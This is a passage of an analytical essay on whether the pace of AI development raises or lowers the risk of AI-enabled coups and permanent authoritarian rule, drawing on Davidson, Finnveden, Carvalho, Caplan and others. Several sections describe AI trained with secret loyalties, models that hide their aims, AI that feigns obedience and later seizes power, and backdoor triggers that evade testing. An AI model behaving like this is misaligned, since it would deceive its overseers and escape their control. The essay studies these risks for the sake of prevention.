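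A lead can protect citizens in software security. Suppose an American company uses the best available model to find flaws in phone software, while governments that make spyware can use only open models that are four to seven months behind. The company then has roughly that long to fix each flaw before the governments can find it the same way. K3's low score on cyberattacks suggests the gap in this area is real, although governments can also buy spyware or find flaws without AI.

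The time available for repairs depends on the length of the lead. A faster world pace leaves that time about the same but would increase the number of flaws to repair. Releasing a model's weights ends that lead permanently, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The AI Security Institute calls the resulting danger "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." Repairs also reach people unevenly. People with old phones that no longer get updates stay exposed, and such phones are most common in poor countries, where many of the world's dictatorships are.

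Citizens of dictatorships also have less access to the best AI than the police who watch them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China, and the law there requires approved chatbots to follow the government's political line. A Chinese dissident can try to reach a foreign service with software that evades the censors, or run a small open model at home, while a police department can run a much larger model on its own servers and connect it to its files.

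## Rulers, insiders and elite capture

The argument for speed assumes that the people who gain power from faster AI will stay accountable to everyone else. Constitutions and elections help keep leaders accountable, but only if soldiers, officials and judges side with the law against a leader who breaks it. Dictators, too, have needed the cooperation of many people who could withdraw it. AI that does those people's work could free rulers in both democracies and dictatorships from this need.

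### Why rulers have needed other people

The people closest to a dictator have usually been the most dangerous to him. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* covers the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a regular procedure such as an election or a hereditary succession. Svolik could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders, meaning people from the ruler's inner circle, government or security forces, removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that coups have become a smaller share of the total since the Cold War.

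These removals rarely brought freedom by themselves. Ben Ali, for example, became Tunisia's dictator in 1987 by ousting the previous one. But insiders also help decide whether popular uprisings succeed. In December 1989 a crowd of about 100,000 in Bucharest turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ordered his security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest.

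Relying on soldiers also gives them power over the ruler. Svolik points out that an army strong enough to crush the opposition is strong enough to remove the ruler, and that armies use this leverage to demand money, independence and influence over policy. After the Honduran military brought a president to power in the 1950s, it won complete control of its own budget and leadership positions. Ben Ali kept his army small and poorly equipped to avoid this problem.

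Rulers also need people to work, pay taxes and run the state. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a force of rebel troops seized Berlin with little resistance. Workers went on general strike in response, and many civil servants refused to carry out Kapp's orders. He fled after four days, although his soldiers still held the city.

Finally, rulers need information, and the people who supply it have reasons to lie. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* offers a mathematical model in which repression makes this worse. Repression protects the dictator for now, but it means he will suffer more if he loses power. He therefore promotes people for loyalty rather than competence, and their bad advice makes a disastrous decision more likely.

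### How AI could take their place

AI could change rulers' dependence on armed force more than their other dependencies. If a ruler orders troops to fire on a crowd, and each of 20 commanders independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is only 36 percent. If copies of a single AI system control all 20 units, they will probably all behave alike, so the same 5 percent chance of refusal means a 95 percent chance of complete obedience. Real commanders watch one another, so refusals spread more easily than this example assumes, but that spread can bring a ruler down, as it did Ceaușescu.

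The same uniformity could protect citizens. A system that reliably refused to attack unarmed people would refuse in all 20 units at once. The outcome would depend on who trained the system and who could change its instructions.

Automation would reduce a ruler's dependence on workers and taxpayers. A government whose machines ran the power stations, ports and offices could outlast a general strike like the one that defeated the 1920 Kapp Putsch in Germany, and it could pay its police without taxing many people. Oil-rich monarchies are a partial precedent, because oil brings in large revenues and needs few workers. But they still rely on millions of people, many of them foreigners, to keep their countries running.

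Language models could also replace many informers and perhaps advisers. Dictators might then no longer have to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, since an AI adviser could in principle be both.

This is still mostly a forecast, but partial automation could matter well before full automation. A ruler who needs 10,000 loyal officers instead of 100,000 can choose them more carefully and pay them better.

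Automation would also create new insiders. The engineers who maintain a dictator's drones, or the foreign company that updates the software, could turn the drones against him, just as generals could turn their troops. He would have fewer such people to watch, but each could do more damage than a disloyal colonel.

### What a ruler's AI can learn from frightened people

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, doubt that AI can give dictators the accurate information they lack. Democratic leaders learn that a policy is failing from voters, newspapers and opponents. In a dictatorship, citizens hide their opinions, and officials whose careers depend on good figures falsify them. An AI system trained on such data will repeat the falsehoods and make them seem objective. If police have mostly arrested members of one minority, for example, the system will direct more suspicion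 at that minority, and the resulting arrests will seem to confirm it. In a democracy, the victims can at least protest and demand a correction.

Their examples come mostly from China. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases, but when COVID-19 appeared, officials in Wuhan kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings had ended. Xi Jinping presented his campaign against rural poverty as a triumph of big data and AI, but he later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics.

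An experiment by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in San Diego, supports part of this argument. Farrell (2023) describes it in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content, and studied how well AI could learn to censor from such data. Giving the AI more Weibo posts barely helped, because the users had already censored themselves. Adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, which China does not censor, made it significantly more accurate.

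Yang's result also suggests how a dictatorship could get around the problem. Today's language models are trained on text from much of the internet, including uncensored Chinese writing, so they probably start with some of the advantage that the Twitter posts provided. The dataset leaked in 2025 shows that someone in China was already training a language model for censorship. Police can also study behavior instead of opinions, since it is easier to post patriotic slogans than to hide whom one meets and where one travels.

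Finding dissidents is easier than learning what the public wants. A model can learn from exiles what an angry post looks like, but not how many people at home are angry. Farrell notes that conversations abroad differ from the ones Chinese citizens would have without censorship. Better models might estimate hidden anger from other signs, but a ruler has few reliable ways to check the estimate before protests begin.

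A ruler can also survive with poor information. A reader who replied to Farrell observed that the Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 with little reliable data on public opinion, relying instead on local informants and a cohesive elite. Farrell and his coauthors think Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine with a false picture of Ukrainian morale and of his own army, yet he stayed in power for years afterward. Bad information can lead a dictator into ruinous mistakes, and some of them may bring him down, but it does not make him accountable before then.

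### How a small group could take over a democracy

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a president, a general or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. They assume that AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They estimate that if such AI used computing power about as efficiently as the human brain, the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies by 2030. For comparison, the world has about 20 million full-time researchers.

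**Open loyalty to one leader.** Governments and armies could replace staff with AI systems that obey the person at the top. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a country fears war and hurries to buy robot soldiers, and its president insists that they obey him as commander in chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president but do not settle which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will obey the president even when his orders are illegal.

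**Secret loyalty.** A company's chief executive could have the AI systems that do its research make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the military would buy drones that answered to him. By April 2025, researchers had already trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to detect. Davidson and colleagues, who published their report that month, expect both hiding and detection to improve, and they worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they audit.

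A few people could seize power by keeping the strongest AI for themselves and using it to design weapons, hack into the army's robots or find weaknesses in the constitution. This could work even if neither the government nor the army had adopted AI widely. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

These dangers are much greater if one project is far ahead of the others, because nobody outside it would have the expertise to test its systems. They exist whether or not researchers learn to make AI reliably obedient, because obedient AI could obey the plotters, and AI that only pretended to be obedient could help them and then take power from them.

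Davidson and colleagues offer scenarios and do not estimate how many people in such positions would want to seize power, but their concern has a solid historical basis. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals had turned it into a scandal, and Nixon resigned ten months later. An AI system built to execute presidential orders would have sent the dismissal letter without refusing or resigning.

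### When the powerful no longer need workers

A small elite could also gain control without a coup. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes an outcome he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which AI concentrates the economy and then breaks the bargain that holds democracies together.

Power would become concentrated if the best AI kept requiring enormous investment and secret knowledge. Governments competing with China would exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, then finance and protect them, until the companies and the security services became hard to separate. Other businesses would reorganize around AI and could not easily go back. The AI companies could then raise prices, or punish a business or a whole country by cutting off its access.

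Automation would also weaken the government's finances. In the United States, taxes on personal income and payrolls bring in roughly four-fifths of federal revenue. If machines replaced many workers, this revenue would shrink just as more people needed help. Carvalho expects that governments would turn to taxes on companies and capital, and would have to make a deal with AI companies that gave them a say in public spending.

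His deeper worry applies even if many companies compete. He argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the 19th and 20th centuries partly because workers could riot and strike, and because industry needed healthy, educated people. Even feudal lords depended on their peasants. People who owned machines that could do all the work and AI that could suppress unrest would have no such reason to pay for schools, pensions or a universal basic income.

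Pensioners are a good reason to doubt that this must happen. Most no longer work, so by Carvalho's logic elites have little economic reason to support them. Yet he thinks American politicians could hardly end Social Security, the public pension program, even though he considers it unaffordable. Pensioners keep their benefits because they vote. If elections still decide who governs, people whose labor has lost its value could protect themselves the same way.

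That protection depends on somebody enforcing the result of the vote. The economic threat Carvalho describes is therefore much more serious if force is also automated. A government that depends on a few companies for its revenue can still tax and regulate them if it commands the police and answers to voters. But citizens who are no longer economically useful and can no longer count on human soldiers would have very little to bargain with.

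### How speed affects accountability

Faster progress makes a lead of a few months matter more, and automated AI research could make progress much faster. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone will produce three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have an advantage like ChatGPT's over GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page.

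Even without a rival, the public lags behind the companies, which use their models internally before releasing them. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it in April 2025. If AI development were nine times faster, a three-month delay would leave the public behind by more than two years of progress at the ordinary rate. Safety concerns could make the delay longer.

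The people who are supposed to oversee AI would fall behind in the same way. Suppose auditors need three months to check a model for hidden loyalties. In a period of ninefold progress, the developer would have moved on to far stronger models by the time they finished, and might already be using them to run the company. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law would be even further behind.

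Racing also weakens the rules. Carvalho expects competition with China to bring faster deregulation and closer ties between AI companies and the state. Davidson and colleagues expect military rivalry to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons before safeguards are ready.

Advocates of a long American lead therefore also have to consider who in the country would hold it. A two-year lead over China is compatible with accountability if several American companies share it, because each can test the others' systems and expose problems. If one company or government project holds the whole lead, nobody else in the country can check that company or project. Davidson and colleagues warn that a centralized government project could stay ahead for many years, and they advise against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

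Speed is only one influence on the risk of authoritarian lock-in. A slow project that a few officials run in secret could be more dangerous than a fast one that outsiders can inspect. Slower progress gives legislators and auditors more time to act, but they may not use it.

### Safeguards and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that would work against both companies and governments. Developers should train AI to refuse to help with coups or to insert secret loyalties, and have independent groups test whether it refuses. They should also protect their systems even from their own senior executives, and share their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions. Governments should require all this by law or as a condition of purchase. Governments should also buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person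 can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

They also want companies to write rules against misuse into their contracts with governments. They concede that a leader bent on taking power could remove many safeguards, but they think that no one person could remove technically enforced terms of service. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how much protection a company's terms provide.

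Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to the appeals court's opinion as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, directed it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials threatened to force Anthropic to hand over the technology and to blacklist it from defense work.

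Amodei refused on February 26. In Anthropic's statement, he accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But he wrote that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, including mass domestic surveillance. Earlier that day, a Pentagon spokesman had posted that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it, according to DW.

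If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed about very little. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute might be over what each side meant by "surveillance" and "autonomous". The word "lawful" does not settle this. For example, government agencies can often legally buy data about citizens from private companies, and AI could combine those purchases into a detailed profile of almost anyone. Amodei wants to restrict such purchases.

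On March 3 Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic went to two courts because the government had used two separate legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had failed to show that Anthropic threatened national security. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other legal power, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reported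 that Anthropic was considering further review.

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic as a supplier even though it could not remove the company's terms from the contract. A company's refusal therefore limits a government only if other suppliers also refuse or a law backs the refusal. The courts examined the government's conduct in public, and one ruled against it, as courts in a dictatorship rarely do. But they were slow, and the 180 days ended on September 2, three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

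The department also had a reasonable democratic argument. Voters can dismiss the government but not the head of an AI company. An executive who could decide which of an army's operations to support would have some of the power that Davidson and colleagues fear. Company contracts are at best a temporary substitute for laws on what the government may do with AI, and Amodei himself began asking for such laws.

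### Whether competition spreads power

If many people have strong AI, no small group can easily dominate the rest. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge some evidence that strong AI is spreading. One dataset of the most expensive models includes only four groups between 2000 and 2020, but more than 20 after that. They also note that the cost of building a leading model grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to match any given model falls about threefold a year.

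By this arithmetic, if a leading model costs $1 billion today, a leading model in two years will cost about $6 billion, but matching today's model will cost only about $110 million by then. Fewer companies will be able to afford to build a leading model, while many more will be able to match today's. Davidson and colleagues think the rising cost of leading matters more, because AI that improves itself could let the leader pull away. If it does not, the followers will stay close enough to limit what the leader can do.

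Carvalho's essay, written days after the release of DeepSeek's R1, also considers the possibility that AI becomes cheap. He argues that if every country and many small organizations could run AGI on their own computers, AI companies could no longer threaten to cut people off. He still expects some concentration, perhaps among companies that sell services built on AI, and he thinks governments might restrict access in the name of national security.

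Competition limits a company's boss better than it limits a head of state. Customers can leave a company whose chief executive abuses his position, and rival companies can examine its products and warn the public. But when a company objects to a government's demands, competition can strengthen the government, because another company may take the contract. Wide access to AI is of limited use against a ruler who owns the drones. A citizen with an excellent model on a laptop can find the illegal clause in a contract or draft a lawsuit, but winning the lawsuit only helps if somebody enforces the judgment.

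Buying military AI from several suppliers has the same limit. Suppose three companies each control a third of an army's robots, and each has a 10 percent chance of having built in a secret loyalty. If the companies act independently, the chance that all three have done so is one in a thousand, and even then the robots would probably be loyal to different people. But if all three contracts require the robots to obey the president even when his orders are illegal, he can control the whole force without any secret loyalties.

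## Whether advanced AI could make authoritarian rule permanent

A ruler whose soldiers, police and officials were machines would no longer have to fear that they might refuse orders. But the dictatorship could still end because the ruler died, it lost a war, or its people saw that others lived better abroad. The first premise of the argument against faster AI development is that advanced AI would remove the causes that have ended authoritarian regimes so far, so the premise has to hold for each of these causes.

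### Why totalitarian states did not last

The economist Bryan Caplan examined why totalitarianism has been short-lived in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In excerpts he posted on the economics site Econlib in 2005, Caplan asks whether totalitarianism was bound to fade or did so by accident. If it always fades within decades, it is not a long-run threat, but if it faded by accident, later rulers could learn from earlier mistakes.

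Caplan argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last. But a state that competes with richer, freer countries falls behind unless it lets its future leaders study those countries' science and economies, and some of them then come to doubt the system they will inherit. In a later Econlib post (2010), Caplan blames the Soviet collapse on half-hearted Communists such as Mikhail Gorbachev. He thinks Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have killed dissidents and then anyone who had visited the West, and would have stayed in power.

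Nobody can test that claim, and there have been too few totalitarian states to draw firm conclusions. China also complicates it. Deng Xiaoping relaxed Mao's system, but the Communist Party still governs, which suggests that a softer successor can end totalitarian rule while helping authoritarian rule survive.

A ruler's death may also matter less for dictatorships in general than for these few states. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age.

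Caplan thinks two changes could resolve the dilemma. One is technology that helps with succession. An early version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists his examples, including better surveillance, ways to engineer people's behavior, and longer lives for leaders. The other is a world with no free countries left, because then nobody could compare the regime with a free country, and the regime would have no rival to keep up with. Caplan therefore regards movement toward world government as the great political danger.

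### What AGI would do to each cause

Finnveden and colleagues extend Caplan's list and ask which causes of instability would survive the arrival of AGI.

| What has destabilized states | Example | What AGI could change | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | One power could become too strong for anyone to invade | A single dominant power |
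| Aging and death | Deng relaxed Mao's system | AI systems need not die, and better medicine might stop rulers from aging | AI that keeps the ruler's goals |
| New technology that favors new values | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | No invention would give a weak group enough of an advantage to win | A dominant power with loyal AI |
| Rebellion | Romania's army stopped obeying Ceaușescu | Loyal machines could replace supporters and outnumber opponents | Reliably obedient AI |

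Isolation without dominance has not been enough to prevent change permanently. Japan almost entirely gave up guns while it was cut off from the world, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

As the last column shows, the argument depends on someone being able to build AI that reliably pursues a regime's goals for a very long time, and on the regime facing no serious rival. Finnveden and colleagues defend the argument step by step, from storing the regime's goals to suppressing its rivals.

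### Storing a ruler's values

Written doctrine leaves gaps. The Bible doesn't mention genetic engineering, for example, and nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought. AGI could fill such gaps. A dictator might spend years explaining his doctrine to an AI system, including how it applies to unusual cases, and his successors could then consult that system indefinitely. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into a computer, the regime could consult a copy of the dictator himself.

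Digital storage can keep such a mind almost free of errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of damage, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. With five copies it is about once in 100,000, and with seven about once in 3 million. Other error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

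Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by doing each part several times. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice the hardware of one with a million steps.

These methods assume that errors are independent, but a fire can destroy every copy in a building. The regime would therefore have to spread copies around the world and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then erase them all. This is the best-supported step, since engineers can already do most of what it requires, apart from building the mind itself.

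### AI that carries the values out

A perfect record of a dictator's wishes is useless if the AI systems that act on it pursue other goals. Researchers have not solved the alignment problem, or how to get AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

Finnveden and colleagues think a regime would need to solve only an easier version of the AI alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so the regime would not have to control anything far smarter than its own experts. Its AI would not have to match the best unsafe systems either, because a dominant regime could ban those. It could then use slow and expensive safety methods that a company in a race would reject. The AI's values could also differ somewhat from the ruler's, since he might prefer an AI that shares most of his values to a long line of human heirs who might share few of them.

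In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Veitch points out that dictatorships control people through fear and appeals to loyalty, but nobody can jail or frighten an AI agent, and its loyalty would only be simulated. It could also copy itself and move abroad. A regime that relies on economic growth for its legitimacy would also have to manage many citizens whose work had lost its value.

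Veitch is right that punishment would not work on AI, but a regime needs punishment only when its agents' goals differ from its own. Simulated loyalty would be enough if the AI behaved loyally in every situation. The disagreement is over whether anyone can make AI that reliable. Veitch expects that nobody will, but offers little support for this.

The objection is stronger for the years before anyone solves the alignment problem. A dictator who gave unreliable AI control of his army could lose his power to it, as could a democratic government. If alignment fails and people keep building more capable systems, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world. That would prevent authoritarian lock-in by human rulers but leave people no freer.

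### Keeping the values from drifting

An AI system that works in the world has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. If its goals are separate from the rest of its reasoning, new facts will not affect them. But human values are mixed up with habits, intuitions and experience, and AI values may be too.

Even a system with a perfect memory has to interpret its goals in new situations. Suppose a dictator orders his AI to protect the Party's rule, and a century later the Party splits into two factions that both claim his legacy. The AI has to decide which faction is the Party, and its decision could change the regime.

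Finnveden and colleagues suggest several checks. For a difficult decision, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which has had no time to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also start several copies and give them the same evidence in different orders. If their answers depended on the order, the regime would know it had a problem. For everyday work, it could reset systems to a tested state as often as possible and have less experienced copies supervise the others.

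A majority vote among copies removes only random drift. If the same argument would persuade every copy, they would all change their minds together, and their unanimous vote would be wrong from the regime's point of view. The comparison with less experienced copies is meant to catch this, since those copies could recognize from a summary that the experienced ones had broken a rule the founders never wanted broken.

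Testing could also miss a disloyal AI that misbehaves only when it sees a signal testers cannot produce, such as the two prime factors of a number so large that nobody knows how to factor it. The AI could check those factors in a moment. The regime could closely supervise the AI whenever such a signal appeared, or look for disloyalty in its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a regime willing to devote the resources could eventually build AI it understood well enough.

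As a last resort, a regime could ban any idea that destabilized its AI, then halt philosophy, and finally halt technological progress, so that its AI never encountered a situation the founders had not considered.

This last resort works only for a regime with no rivals, because a single country that froze its technology would fall behind the others. This is Caplan's dilemma, with AI systems in place of young Communists. Drift is therefore a more serious obstacle to national lock-in than to global lock-in.

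### Holding power over everyone else

The final step assumes a "dominant institution", a regime with uncontested military and economic power and as many loyal AI systems as it wants. Because those systems would do all the essential work, people could threaten the regime only by attacking it, and the regime could watch for attacks.

In principle, an authoritarian regime could assign an AI to watch every person. In 2022, renting hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, some seven times the world's economic output. The price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, the cost would fall to $0.7 trillion a year in 12 to 39 years. AGI could make computing prices fall faster and make the world much richer.

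A dominant regime would probably need much less surveillance than that. It would have to stop people from building powerful weapons, founding a rival power or leaving for parts of space it did not control, but it might not care what they said or believed. Caplan thinks that the totalitarian governments of the 20th century needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn people into willing servants. A regime that wanted only to keep power could therefore be less cruel than Stalin's and much harder to remove.

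The argument is weaker on how any regime would become dominant. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that the institution could last if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes ways a regime could become dominant without such an agreement.

One way a country could outgrow all others without attacking them is through accelerating growth. Suppose its economy at time t is proportional to e raised to the power t², so that its growth rate keeps rising, and a rival follows the same path one unit of time behind. The leader's economy is about 20 times the rival's when the rival reaches t = 1, and about 150 times when it reaches t = 2. With steady growth, the ratio would stay constant. Another way is to settle space first. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's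 output, so a country that built industry in space could draw on far more energy than its rivals.

Rivals would probably anticipate this. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a country about to fall hopelessly behind would have a reason to attack while it still could. Countries that are behind can also copy or steal the leader's technology. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. A new dictatorship would have to keep its advantage long enough to turn it into control of the world.

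Lock-in might be possible without a single winner, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could let governments make binding promises that last indefinitely. Two dictatorships could program their armies to obey a treaty that divided the world between them, and neither could leave it even if both came to regret it. Each could then prevent change in its own society without fearing the other. Each side would have to verify what the other's AI would do, which nobody can do today.

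David Althaus, who studies long-term risks from fanatical ideologies, thinks autocracies might cooperate even without such technology. He cites the wartime alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan, and the looser ties between Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela today. He estimates that autocracies produce about 20 to 25 percent of world output, and thinks a group of them might keep a similar share of the future. But the wartime alliance lost, and shared hostility to democracy has not been enough to make autocracies trust one another. The Soviet Union and China, both Communist, fought on their border in 1969.

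### How sure the argument is

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that values could be stored and that a dominant institution could last. They are less certain that anyone could build AI that shares a regime's goals and keeps them. They know of no credible argument that complete stability is impossible, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to.

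Their confidence also depends on how long the institution must last. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, since a regime could last that long without expanding into space. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel and might bring contact with aliens, but leaving aliens aside, they think even this is more likely than not to be possible. A thousand-year dictatorship would be much easier to sustain.

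Natural disasters would pose little threat on that timescale. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one would be 99.9 percent over a thousand years and 37 percent over a million. A society run by AI would be even less vulnerable, because it could not catch diseases and would not need crops.

All of these judgments are about what would be feasible, not what is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could not later change, though some past dictators seem to have wanted to. A group could also reach permanent rule without ever deciding to, by making its rule a little more secure each decade.

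### Estimates of the likelihood

The best-known numerical estimates of the risk come from Caplan and 80,000 Hours. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan quoted his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. The chance would be 25 percent if the world came to have only one country, and 0.1 percent if the number of countries did not fall. These figures are consistent only if he puts the chance of a single world state at no more than about 20 percent, and nearly all of the risk he estimates comes from that possibility.

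A much lower figure, about one in 30,000, comes from Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the article's next version for 80,000 Hours. Stephen Clare multiplied three chances:

- a 10 percent chance that someone invents AI that gives its owner a decisive edge over rivals;
- a 3 percent chance that a totalitarian state invents it first, or that the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian;
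- a 1 percent chance that this state manages to use the AI to entrench its rule forever.

The result is 0.003 percent, or one in 33,000, which Clare rounded. If each of the three chances were 10 percent, the result would be one in 1,000, more than 30 times higher. The evidence doesn't rule out 10 percent for any of them. The second chance, for example, depends heavily on whether today's China counts as totalitarian and on how likely an American leader is to seize power.

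Multiplying separate guesses can also mislead when they depend on the same unknown. Suppose there is an even chance that AI makes permanent rule easy. If it does, the three probabilities are 20, 6 and 2 percent, and if not, all three are zero. Each one still averages to Clare's figure, but the overall risk is 0.012 percent, four times his result.

Althaus thought the figure too low, partly because it rests on the assumption that other countries would unite against a totalitarian superpower. He agreed that such a regime is very unlikely to control the whole future, but he thought there was perhaps a more than 1 percent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a significant part of it.

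The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible within about a century, a 25 percent chance that someone tries it, and a 5 percent chance that they succeed. The combined chance is 0.3 percent, about 100 times the earlier version's figure.

| Estimate | What would have to happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts 1,000 more | 5% |
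| Clare's first calculation | A totalitarian regime controls the world forever | 0.003% |
| Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of the future | Perhaps over 1% |
| 80,000 Hours' current calculation | Someone uses new technology to entrench their rule, within about a century | 0.3% |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, partly because they describe different events. None of them covers authoritarian rule that falls short of totalitarianism, and including it would raise the risk. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%" but still treats the problem as worth working on. That is reasonable when the harm would be so large, but such estimates are too uncertain to determine how fast AI should advance.

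### What this means for pace

If AGI is what makes authoritarian lock-in feasible, free societies cannot avoid the danger by developing AI faster, because that would bring AGI sooner. Faster development could only help them prevent a lock-in that is possible without AGI. Digital repression has so far fallen far short of producing one, even on generous assumptions about its effects.

The exception is if the first country to build AGI decides the outcome. The methods that could preserve a dictatorship could also preserve free elections, so a democracy that won the race might be able to prevent authoritarian lock-in permanently. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values.

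Whether this justifies speed depends on how the race affects the winner. Suppose the risk of lock-in is 2 percent if a democracy builds AGI first and 10 percent if a dictatorship does, and the democracy has a 60 percent chance of being first. The total risk is 5.2 percent. A crash program that raises the democracy's chance to 80 percent lowers the total risk to 3.6 percent. But if haste weakens the democracy's safeguards and raises its own risk from 2 to 5 percent, the total becomes 6 percent. In this example, the program reduces the total risk only if the democracy's own risk stays below 4 percent. If both sides speed up equally and the democracy's chance stays at 60 percent, the program doesn't lower the risk, and the danger arrives sooner.

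Rapid change could also give rulers a stronger motive to lock in their power. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could speed up the technological and social changes that cause wars and shifts in power. If events moved ten times as fast and nothing else changed, the average dictatorship's yearly chance of collapse would rise from about 3.7 percent to about 31 percent. A dictator who wanted only to stay in power until he died would then need a regime far more stable than any today, and once he had built it, making it last much longer might take little extra effort. Elected leaders facing the same turmoil could have similar reasons to hold on to emergency powers.

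The time between AGI and the first feasible lock-in also matters. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in might become possible only years after AGI, because engineers might need that time to develop AI with stable enough goals. They also think AI well below human level in some areas might be enough for lock-in. A long gap would give rivals time to catch up, so being first would matter less, while a short gap would leave almost no time to agree on limits afterward. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue that countries have to work out how to share power before AI research takes off, since a country that had clearly won would have little reason to share it.

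## Whether slowing AI would need authoritarian control

More time before AGI helps free societies only if they can get it without building the authoritarian control they fear. The two sides disagree about whether this is possible, partly because they are thinking of different kinds of slowdown, which require very different powers.

| Kind of slowdown | What somebody must watch | Who watches | What power they need |
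|---|---|---|---|
| One company's delay | The company's own models | Its staff and any outsiders it invites | None over anyone else |
| One country's rules | AI companies and large data centers in that country | A national regulator | Fines and orders to stop |
| An agreement among leading states | Large data centers, chip shipments and the strongest models | Each side's inspectors and intelligence agencies | Access to sites, and the threat of sanctions or of leaving the agreement |
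| A worldwide halt | Nearly all advanced AI chips, and AI researchers | A coalition of the strongest states | Sanctions, and perhaps force, against countries that refuse |

### One company's delay

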